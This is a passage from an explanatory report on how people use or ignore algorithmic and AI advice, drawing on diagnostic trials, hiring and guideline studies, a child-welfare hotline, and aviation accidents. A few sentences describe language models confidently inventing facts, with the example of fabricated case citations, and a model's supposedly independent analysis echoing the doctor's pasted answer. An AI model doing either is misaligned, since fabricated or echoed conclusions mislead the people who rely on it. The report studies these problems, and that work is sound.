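| −3 points | 6% | 11% | 37% | 33% | 46% |

When the texture is worth +1, the errors nearly cancel. Double counting makes the radiologist's estimate much too high, but underweighting lowers it to 63 percent, close to the correct 67.

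When the texture is worth −1, the radiologist moves in the wrong direction. The AI's estimate is only 20 percent even with the shadow taken into account, so it should reassure a radiologist whose own estimate rests largely on that shadow. The radiologist instead treats it as evidence for the condition, because it is higher than the 11 percent base rate. Underweighting the AI's estimate makes this error smaller, but the radiologist would have done better without seeing the estimate at all.

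The errors compound when the texture is worth −3. The AI's strong reassurance looks weak because the shadow hides much of it, and the radiologist then discounts what remains. As a result, the radiologist's estimate is 46 percent when the correct answer is 11 percent.

In this model, underweighting the AI's advice cannot make readers worse off if they give their own opinion its proper weight, because it only stops them short of the right answer. Underweighting alone therefore cannot explain why the AI did harm, but double counting can. Double counting also explains why radiologists, on average, raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, although readers who combined the evidence correctly would have lowered theirs. Fear of liability might make radiologists reluctant to lower an estimate, but they did lower theirs when the AI was confident that a condition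 was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the real readings by how double counting would affect each one. The table shows how much the average error changed when radiologists saw the AI's advice, where an error of 1 means the radiologist was certain and wrong.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
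| Makes its evidence look too weak | 25% | −0.095 | −0.018 |
| Makes its evidence look too strong | 52% | +0.032 | +0.001 |
| Makes its evidence point the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | +0.023 |

The three actual changes, weighted by how common they are, add up to almost zero, which matches the average effect. The model predicts the direction of each change but badly underestimates the sizes. In the largest group, it predicts that the two errors will cancel almost exactly, yet the radiologists got worse. Ordinary variation between two readings of the same X-ray may explain some of the gap, since the researchers sorted the cases partly by the radiologist's own first answer. The model describes the kinds of mistake people made well, but is less accurate about how much harm each mistake did.

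The estimates are also averages, and individuals varied widely. About 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones did.

### When one party should decide alone

When a radiologist and an AI decide a case together, the decision is often worse than if one of them had decided alone. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, a hospital would let the AI handle the cases where a human opinion is not worth its cost, and show its predictions to a radiologist in all the others.

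In the invented case, when the texture is worth −1, the AI alone is 13 points from the correct answer, the radiologist alone is 17 points away, and the radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction is 21 points away. When the texture is worth −3, seeing the prediction helps the radiologist a little, but the AI alone is far closer. The radiologist who has seen the prediction does best only when the texture is worth +1, where the errors happen to offset each other.

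Agarwal and colleagues found much the same with real cases. When the AI gave a condition a very low probability, seeing that prediction improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone did even better. Radiologists working without the AI did best when its prediction was uncertain. The researchers then worked out the cheapest way to assign cases for cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should involve a radiologist grows to 51 percent, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction.

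The researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed dividing cases between AI and clinicians in practice. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026), the AI would read the cases it is confident about. Clinicians would read the rest and see the AI's prediction only when they were unsure.

The calculation covers one condition at a time, although a single X-ray can show several. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they did in the experiment, but radiologists who know that the AI has removed the easy cases might be more suspicious of the rest. The split depends on the AI too, and a newer system that also read the patient's history would probably leave less for the radiologist to add.

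### Doctors diagnosing with language models

A doctor has to ask a chatbot for advice, whereas a probability can appear on the screen unprompted, and the chatbot's answer depends on the question. This makes the best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), harder to interpret. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored both the doctors' reasoning and their final diagnoses.

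The doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent. The trial did not establish that the doctors had ignored good advice, although many readers concluded that they had. The researchers had refined their own prompt for GPT-4, while the doctors wrote theirs without training, so some doctors may never have seen answers as good as the ones the researchers got. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that nobody tested any of the proposed explanations, including poor prompts and doctors' attachment to their first impressions.

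Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, dealt with the prompting problem by having doctors paste the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own diagnosis and then compared it with theirs. Using the same cases and scoring method, 70 doctors averaged 85 percent when they consulted the AI first and 82 percent when they consulted it second, while doctors with conventional resources averaged 75 percent. The AI alone scored 87 percent in the main results (90 in the abstract), not significantly more than the doctors who used it. Much of the shortfall in the 2024 trial may therefore have come from how doctors obtained the advice.

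The trial also revealed a new source of double counting. When doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, the AI's supposedly independent analysis appeared, from the transcripts, to rely on those answers. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation is then partly counting their own opinion twice.

Two trials from 2026 showed every doctor a fixed answer, so they measure the response to advice more directly. In one, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, gave up to three possible diagnoses for complex cases. Their answers included the correct diagnosis 37.2 percent of the time without AI and 57.5 percent of the time after they saw GPT-5's suggestions. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 percent.

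In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and left the other 93 wrong, which is clear under-reliance. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong, but those 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so the figure doesn't show how well doctors resist bad advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how doctors responded to both correct and incorrect advice. They asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Doctors switched answers in 110 of the 171 cases where they were initially wrong and the model was right, and kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were initially right and the model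 was wrong.

These doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they would have been right more often if they had always followed the model's advice. They kept 31 right answers by resisting bad advice and missed 61 by resisting good advice. The published counts imply that the model was right 87.5 percent of the time, about five points more often than the doctors who consulted it.

Doctors accepted correct advice 77 percent of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, and 34 percent otherwise. But when the advice was wrong, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the advice, compared with 2 of 25 if they saw no support. The sources may not have caused all of this, since a doctor who finds an answer convincing may also judge its sources more generously. Still, making advice more persuasive can both reduce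 under-reliance and increase over-reliance.

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | about a tenth |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% | about 60–80% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% | about half |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 87.5% | about 70% |

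The failure to improve in 2024 now looks like an exception. Newer trials report gains, although doctors in them still score below the model they consult. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* (2025) found that access to GPT-4o improved performance in a trial of 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. In another trial, in a lower-middle-income country, doctors scored 71.4 percent with a language model and 42.6 percent without. All 60 doctors had been trained in AI beforehand, according to the trial's preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, so the result does not show how much the training contributed.

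People with less expertise may accept advice more easily. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students made the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time with ChatGPT-4o and 32.4 percent without it. Students using the model also did better than the model alone. The trial used only three cases.

Written cases make a language model look better than it would with real patients, because someone has already selected the relevant facts. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a model with real patients at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers, who have less training than doctors, wrote a care plan and could revise it after reading the model's comments. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient and judged both versions of the plan without knowing which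 was which.

The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and said the advice was helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Recommendations on tests and drugs were about as likely to move a plan away from the examining doctor's choice as towards it, and the health workers were barely better than chance at picking the useful ones. They needed to get better at telling which recommendations to use, because giving the advice more weight would not have helped them much.

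### Overruling tests and guidelines

The X-ray and chatbot experiments compared experts with a panel or an answer key under artificial conditions. Two other studies examined the outcomes of decisions made in ordinary work.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers at 131 locations. The companies adopted the test at different times, so the study could compare locations that had it with those that did not yet. New hires stayed about 15 percent longer once managers had the scores. Managers could still overrule the test. The more often they did, the sooner their hires left, even when their applicants had similar scores.

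This shows that managers who made many exceptions were not, on the whole, using better information to find people who would stay, though it does not show that every exception was a mistake. The managers might have been looking for productive workers rather than ones who would stay, so the researchers also examined output per hour at some of the companies and concluded that this was unlikely to explain the result.

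The medical study concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Anticoagulants reduce the risk of stroke but increase the risk of bleeding, and guidelines advise doctors which patients should take them. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, searched doctors' notes to find when each doctor first mentioned a guideline. Doctors followed the guidelines more closely from then on but still often departed from them, so not knowing the guidelines explained only some of the departures.

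The researchers then asked whether the remaining departures matched differences in how much patients stood to gain from treatment. Angelova and colleagues report that most did not, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. They found something similar in their own work on bail judges, most of whom used private information badly.

### The case for the experts

Experts often know something that the algorithm does not. In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists' own estimates helped to predict the panel's verdict even among cases with the same AI prediction, and the patient's history made those estimates more accurate. But a perfect combination of the AI and a typical radiologist would have been only modestly better than the AI alone, outperforming 86 percent of the radiologists rather than 78 percent.

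A guideline may also fit a patient poorly. In slides titled *Are Guidelines Worth Following*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) note that clinical trials usually exclude higher-risk patients and that guidelines often don't cover complicated ones. Such patients are common. One in five people on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, has at least five chronic conditions, and half take at least five medicines. Applying a guideline to them means extrapolating from other patients, and a doctor who departs from it may be right for reasons that aren't in any dataset, such as a history of falls or a patient's fear of bleeding.

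Unrecorded reasons of this kind weaken the evidence against the doctors, because the atrial fibrillation study could test only for measured differences between patients. They are a less convincing defence of the hiring managers, because the managers' exceptions led to shorter employment.

Angelova and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues which found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medicines. Doctors have every reason to choose well for themselves and their families, so carelessness or indifference is an unlikely explanation. The departures may reflect real expertise, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. But lower adherence does not show that doctors and their relatives are healthier as a result, and doctors can be as overconfident about their own treatment as about anyone else's.

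## When reviewers ignore advice and when they defer to it

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave an AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. In a mammography experiment, other radiologists gave the advice they received too much weight. *Augmentation or erosion* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to place mammograms in standard diagnostic categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

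| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had made up the AI, and its 30 percent error rate is high. The gap between the two columns also includes the help from correct suggestions, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones. Even so, many of these radiologists almost certainly accepted categories they would have rejected on their own.

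A reviewer's profession therefore does not determine whether they ignore advice or defer to it. Some conditions make people more willing to follow any advice, right or wrong, which reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Both can fall when conditions help people tell right advice from wrong.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Other medical studies have also found deference, though usually less. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, and 10 percent of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians replaced their own correct decision with the computer's wrong one in 6 percent of cases.

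These two rates are not comparable because the first is a share of wrong readings, while the second appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the computer was right or the clinician was already wrong. For example, if the computer contradicted a correct decision in 12 percent of cases, a 6 percent rate would mean that clinicians followed it in half of those cases.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, the dermatology doctors gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model wrongly contradicted them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when a language model was wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible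 AI*, point out that these models write fluently and confidently even when they invent facts, which makes errors hard to spot. Their example is lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six nonexistent cases.

Evidence from government is mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that police have followed incorrect algorithmic advice even when their task was to oversee the algorithm. But most of the front-line officials Snow interviewed for *From satisficing to artificing* described combining the algorithm's advice with their own judgment. Ignoring it was the next most common response, and deference was rare. Interviews may miss some deference, since an official who has stopped questioning a tool may not realise it.

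### A good record and hidden errors

People defer more to a tool that has usually been right. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2016 systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose checking a recommendation takes two minutes. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time, a reviewer who checks everything spends 20 minutes, on average, for each wrong recommendation. If the tool is right 99 percent of the time, that rises to 200 minutes, and a busy reviewer may stop checking.

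Patients could still be better off with the more accurate tool, even if reviewers check it less. The weaker tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a reviewer who catches 80 of them lets 20 through. The better tool makes only ten, so a reviewer who never checks lets ten through. But those remaining errors may be unusually harmful, or the tool may get worse without anyone noticing. The mammography experiment imitated the second case, since its suggestions were perfect at first and then often wrong.

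An algorithm's errors can also reduce reviewers' confidence in it only if they notice them. A doctor who knows that a patient has stopped taking a drug can see at once that an interaction alert is false, but has no such clue when an algorithm assigns a mammogram to the wrong category. This may be why doctors can dismiss nearly all drug alerts and yet accept a wrong reading of a scan.

### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

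A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff notice wrong advice in real work. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The riskiest reports were labelled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave them uninvestigated. For a time, some of the data used to calculate the scores wrongly appeared as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones the model should have produced.

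Staff did respond to the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71 percent of the reports that earned the mandatory label, up from 58 percent of earlier reports that would have earned it. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, so the tool changed which families they chose to investigate.

But they did not follow it blindly. Staff investigated 66 percent of the reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. These investigations often found families who needed help. More than half of the underscored reports that staff investigated led the county to offer the family services, compared with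 15 percent of the others.

This is some of the best field evidence that people can override selectively, but staff may not have recognised that the scores were faulty. They could still open the family's records, which held the correct information, so a worker who read the records and ignored the score would have corrected the error without noticing it. The change in decisions after August 2016 shows that staff as a group were using the scores, but it doesn't show how often anyone judged a score to be wrong. Most of the errors were also small.

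De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the staff had access to the records and had done the job before the tool existed. The radiologists in the mammography experiment could also see the evidence for themselves, but a family's past contact with the authorities is probably easier to find in a file than a faint abnormality is to see in an image. Information separate from the algorithm's advice helps only if the reviewer can interpret it and has time to look at it.

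### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

A warning system gives advice even when it is silent, because silence implies that nothing is wrong. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* therefore distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when it is silent. "Reliance" usually covers following any advice, so "trusting silence" is a clearer name for Meyer's narrower sense. In Meyer's example, a cockpit light warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot may doubt the light when it comes on and still assume, when it is off, that there is no ice.

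Acting on an alarm makes sense if alarms are usually right, and trusting silence makes sense if silences are usually right. The share of alarms that are right is the positive predictive value, and the share of silences that are right is the negative predictive value. The table gives both values for the earlier example of hospital software that screens 10,000 orders.

| | Orders | Dangerous | Chance that an order is dangerous |
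|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 10,000 | 50 | 1 in 200 |
| Software raises an alert | 1,040 | 45 | 1 in 23 |
| Software is silent | 8,960 | 5 | 1 in 1,792 |

A doctor has good reason to doubt an alert and to trust an order that triggers none, since most alerts are false and nearly all orders without one are safe. These habits become dangerous if the doctor dismisses alerts unread and also stops checking for interactions, assuming the software will catch them. Suppose the doctor would have spotted 30 of the 50 dangerous orders without the software but now spots none. The hospital would then have been safer without it. The hospital's records would show an override rate of 100 percent, which looks like complete distrust, even though the doctor has come to rely on the software to catch interactions.

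Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms and missed failures affect compliance and reliance separately. Students used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for system failures. Some had an automated aid that announced failures. One version of the aid caught all 40 failures in 80 trials but raised 32 false alarms. Another raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both were right in 60 percent of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

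Students with the false-alarm version agreed with 93 percent of its true alarms and 35 percent of its false ones, because they could check the gauge. But they also stopped trusting the aid when it was quiet, even though it never missed a failure. During those quiet periods, they steered worse than students with a perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They also detected failures less well than students with no aid. Students whose aid sometimes missed failures acted on every true alarm and caught 95 percent of the failures it missed.

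The experiment suggests that false alarms can damage trust in a whole system, so ignoring alarms while trusting silence may be less common than the arithmetic implies. But each group had only about eight students, who saw after every trial whether they had been right. Doctors see false alerts all day but seldom learn that the software missed something, so their trust in silence could last much longer.

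### Experience, confidence and time

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects people's response to its advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify aircraft as friendly or enemy from a few visible features. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which they saw each picture for seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

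Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. They conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot judge it about right.

The switching rates alone do not establish this. The researchers randomly chose whether each recommendation would be right, so the advice was right about half the time, although participants did not know that. In the harder rounds, the picture could also hide a feature that participants needed, so following the AI was not clearly a mistake. The evidence is also thin at the top of the scale, because three-quarters of participants scored below about a third of the maximum and only 25 people answered both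 questions about AI correctly.

A better test is whether people changed their answers in the right direction. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made after algorithmic advice were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. This suggests that knowledge of AI may help some people use its advice better, though people who know more about AI may differ in other ways.

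*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the task in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 of the original participants, members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to check it, the cadets followed it an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent. The cadets knew more about AI, but after controlling for group, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets' advantage may have come from military training or from some other difference between the groups. One such difference is that the public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar.

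The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably overstates their aversion. The paper describes the count as covering only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. These should be about half of all trials with AI advice, because there were two possible answers and the advice was right at random. Yet the paper counts 516 of the easier rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 in which the 236 cadets would have seen AI advice. Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably cases where the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

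Confidence makes people less willing to take advice of any kind. In the nine-country experiment, people who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent of the time for people who got none right. Resisting advice is sensible if the confident people are better at the task. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but the self-rated financial experts in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment resisted sound advice. Few experiments test real experts. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

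Studies differ on whether heavier workloads make people follow advice more or less. People in the nine-country experiment followed the AI about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure to over-reliance. But the clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study accepted fewer reminders when each visit brought more of them. Hurried people probably choose whatever takes least effort, which means dismissing an alert that interrupts an order but accepting a recommendation that supplies the answer. If so, the operator Getto describes, who has a thousand targets to approve in a day, is more likely to defer than a doctor who receives as many alerts.

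### Advice that fits what the reviewer believes

People may be more likely to follow advice when it confirms a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They found no sign of automation bias, since participants did not favour an algorithm's prediction over a human expert's. In a second study, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

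The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. They suspect that a recent scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made officials more careful. The evidence for selective adherence among serving officials is therefore weaker than the second study suggests. The Kentucky judges who overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants behaved similarly, but court data cannot show that stereotypes were the cause.

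Selective adherence can leave the overall override rate unchanged. An official who follows 70 of 100 harsh recommendations about a minority group and 50 of 100 about everyone else has the same override rate, 40%, as a colleague who follows 60 of 100 for each group.

Staff can also adjust the advice to fit their own view before anyone else sees it. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial services, including officers in Virginia who calculate defendants' risk scores. One item in the score is whether the defendant is employed for at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that untaxed work should count, because the item is meant to measure whether a person's time is structured. The officer may be right, but the judge then receives a score that already includes this opinion, and if the judge follows it, the court records agreement with the algorithm.

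### Acting, doing nothing and blame

People can respond differently to advice depending on whether following it means acting or leaving things as they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research finding that people blame others less for harm from inaction than for equal harm from action. This would make a doctor reluctant to stop a drug that a patient already takes, since any harm from the change would look like the doctor's doing. That reluctance is consistent with how clinicians respond to repeated drug alerts, which they almost always override once they have overridden the first.

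The Philadelphia trial of a near-hard stop gives better evidence, because the order lapsed unless the clinician took further action. Clinicians abandoned far more orders than those in the control group did. Some of this difference must be due to the effort of making a phone call, which the trial could not separate from the effect of the new default.

Fear of blame may be one reason staff in Allegheny County were better at correcting scores that were too low. Failing to investigate a case in which a child is later hurt is the more visible mistake, and adding an investigation was also easier than getting a supervisor's approval to skip one. But reviewers do not always lean towards caution. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges, who sometimes received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent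 offenders, but discounted ones that were mistakenly harsh. This fits Albright's argument that a lenient recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame.

*Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. But the effect depends on what they have to justify. If they have to justify only disagreement, they have an incentive to agree. Pressure from managers gave the Penda officers a reason to satisfy the software, and upcoming elections led judges to follow more recommendations to detain, for little apparent benefit.

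Legal liability could create the same incentive. If a doctor dismisses a warning and the patient is harmed, the record will show that the software was right and the doctor overruled it. Yet doctors override most drug alerts even though the software logs every one, so the fear of being sued cannot be a strong influence there. A doctor may feel safe doing what all their colleagues do. The pressure could be greater when an AI flags one abnormality on one scan, because rejecting a specific warning would be much harder to defend than overriding one of thousands of routine alerts.

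### Whether deference grows with time

The available studies do not consistently show the growing deference that the drift thesis predicts.

| Setting | Period | Use of the advice | Other possible influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | 17 months | Rose at the start and stayed higher | Supervisor's approval needed to override the top scores |
| Penda clinics | Under four months | Rose | Software repair, coaching and pressure from managers |
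| Gene-based painkiller alerts | Five years | Steady, at 60–66% accepted | Number of alerts nearly quadrupled |
| Kentucky bail decisions | After the 2011 law | Rose sharply, then fell | Administrators' support faded |
| Virginia sentencing | After the tool's introduction | Appeared to fall | Judges seldom learn whether a score was right |
| Alerts to recruit patients for a clinical trial | 36 weeks | Fell from about 50% to 35% | Not a safety warning |

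In the two cases where use clearly rose and had not fallen back by the end of the study, the organisation was pushing staff to follow the advice. Where courts did not push judges to follow it, use tended to fade. Riley, summarising the research on pretrial tools, similarly reports that any reduction in jailing shrinks over time, sometimes within months. This is evidence against the idea that deference grows automatically, at least for tools whose users rarely see them succeed.

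These studies are weaker evidence about highly accurate tools. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that reliable aids produce the most automation bias, and none of the risk scores or drug alerts studied here was nearly as reliable as the aids that writers on nuclear command worry about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. People may therefore keep trusting a tool that worked well at first even after it gets worse, and may never come to trust one that started badly.

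Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to search 1,339 reported AI incidents for cases in which people had relied on a system without adequate checking. The number of these cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, but their share of all incidents did not clearly rise. Because the database includes only incidents in which something went wrong, it cannot show how often people followed good advice or rejected it.

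Almost no studies both follow the same reviewers for years and establish which advice was right. The Allegheny and painkiller figures are totals for a whole workforce, so some reviewers may have become more deferential while others became less so. Most laboratory experiments last less than a day.

Deference could also grow without any individual changing. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who join the Allegheny hotline after the tool's introduction will be as good at checking it as those who first learned to make decisions without it. If they are not, the workforce will become more deferential as the original staff leave, and a study that followed only the original staff would miss the change.

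## Ignored warnings in aviation, naval combat and missile warning

Mid-air collisions, mistaken shootdowns and false reports of nuclear attack are too rare to count by the hundred thousand, as researchers can with overrides of drug alerts. The evidence on these events comes from inquiries into single cases, calculations, and the more common minor alerts in air traffic control.

### A warning switched off at Guam

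On the night of 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 people. The captain was tired, expected to see the runway, and had descended too early. Controllers on the island had software designed to alert them when an aircraft was below a safe minimum altitude for the area, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the radar centre, had disabled almost all of it.

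Guam's minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) system had covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles, but from February 1995 it covered only the outermost mile of that circle, less than 4 percent of the area. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the US accident investigation, describes the change as intentional, made to eliminate nuisance alarms. Staff prepared it in 1993 as a temporary fix and left no record of who had agreed to it. An inspection in July 1995 noted the change but did not require anyone to reverse it, and the next version of the software kept it.

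The investigators concluded that a working warning system would have alerted the radar controller about 64 seconds before the crash (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022). They judged this enough time for the controller to call the tower, the tower to call the crew, and the crew to climb. They named the crew's errors as the probable cause and the disabled warning as a contributing cause.

The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash. Even with adjusted settings, it produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, the controllers would have received some 16,000 of them in the two and a half years the system was disabled, along with the one alert that could have saved the aircraft. The investigators thought this alert would probably have got the controller's attention. That seems likely but not certain, because the controller had stopped monitoring the flight after passing it to the tower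 and might have become used to false alarms.

The crew also received warnings from a separate system in the cockpit. Twelve seconds before impact, it announced that the aircraft had reached its minimum height, and nobody responded. Three seconds later it warned of a high sink rate, and the first officer replied that the sink rate was okay. If the captain had abandoned the landing at the first warning, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet.

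The FAA in effect overrode thousands of future alerts, without anyone looking at them, when it disabled the controllers' system. Such disregard is hard to detect because it leaves no overrides to count. The FAA later flew test aircraft at 23 other sites and found an area near Florence, South Carolina, where the warning was also disabled and nobody had known.

### Two advisers at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, their computers coordinate to give the crews opposite instructions.

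The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, gives the times of the last events.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb" | TCAS: "descend", and the crew obeys |
| 33 | Copilot points out that TCAS says to climb, and the commanding pilot answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
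| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew tells the controller it is descending |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict too late. He was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen. He also told the Tupolev's crew to look for the other aircraft on their right, when it was on their left.

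The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS and an air traffic controller, and followed the controller. Their flight manual described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, and international rules left pilots free to use their best judgment. There is no sign that false alarms had taught the crew to distrust TCAS, so people can also override an algorithm because they are deferring to someone else.

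The accident also shows that ignoring an advisory system can be most dangerous when only some people do it. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet, and they collided at 34,890. If the Boeing's crew had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below them. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would also have moved apart. TCAS could reverse its instructions when a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only if the aircraft had already separated by more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending together, so they never met this condition.

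The BFU concluded that crews should be required to follow every TCAS instruction immediately. A pilot at night cannot judge another aircraft's height and speed well enough to do better. This is a strong argument against discretion in this task, where the machine has better information, the crew has only seconds, and an unnecessary climb or descent usually does little harm.

### A climbing airliner reported as descending

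On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and it did not answer their radio warnings.

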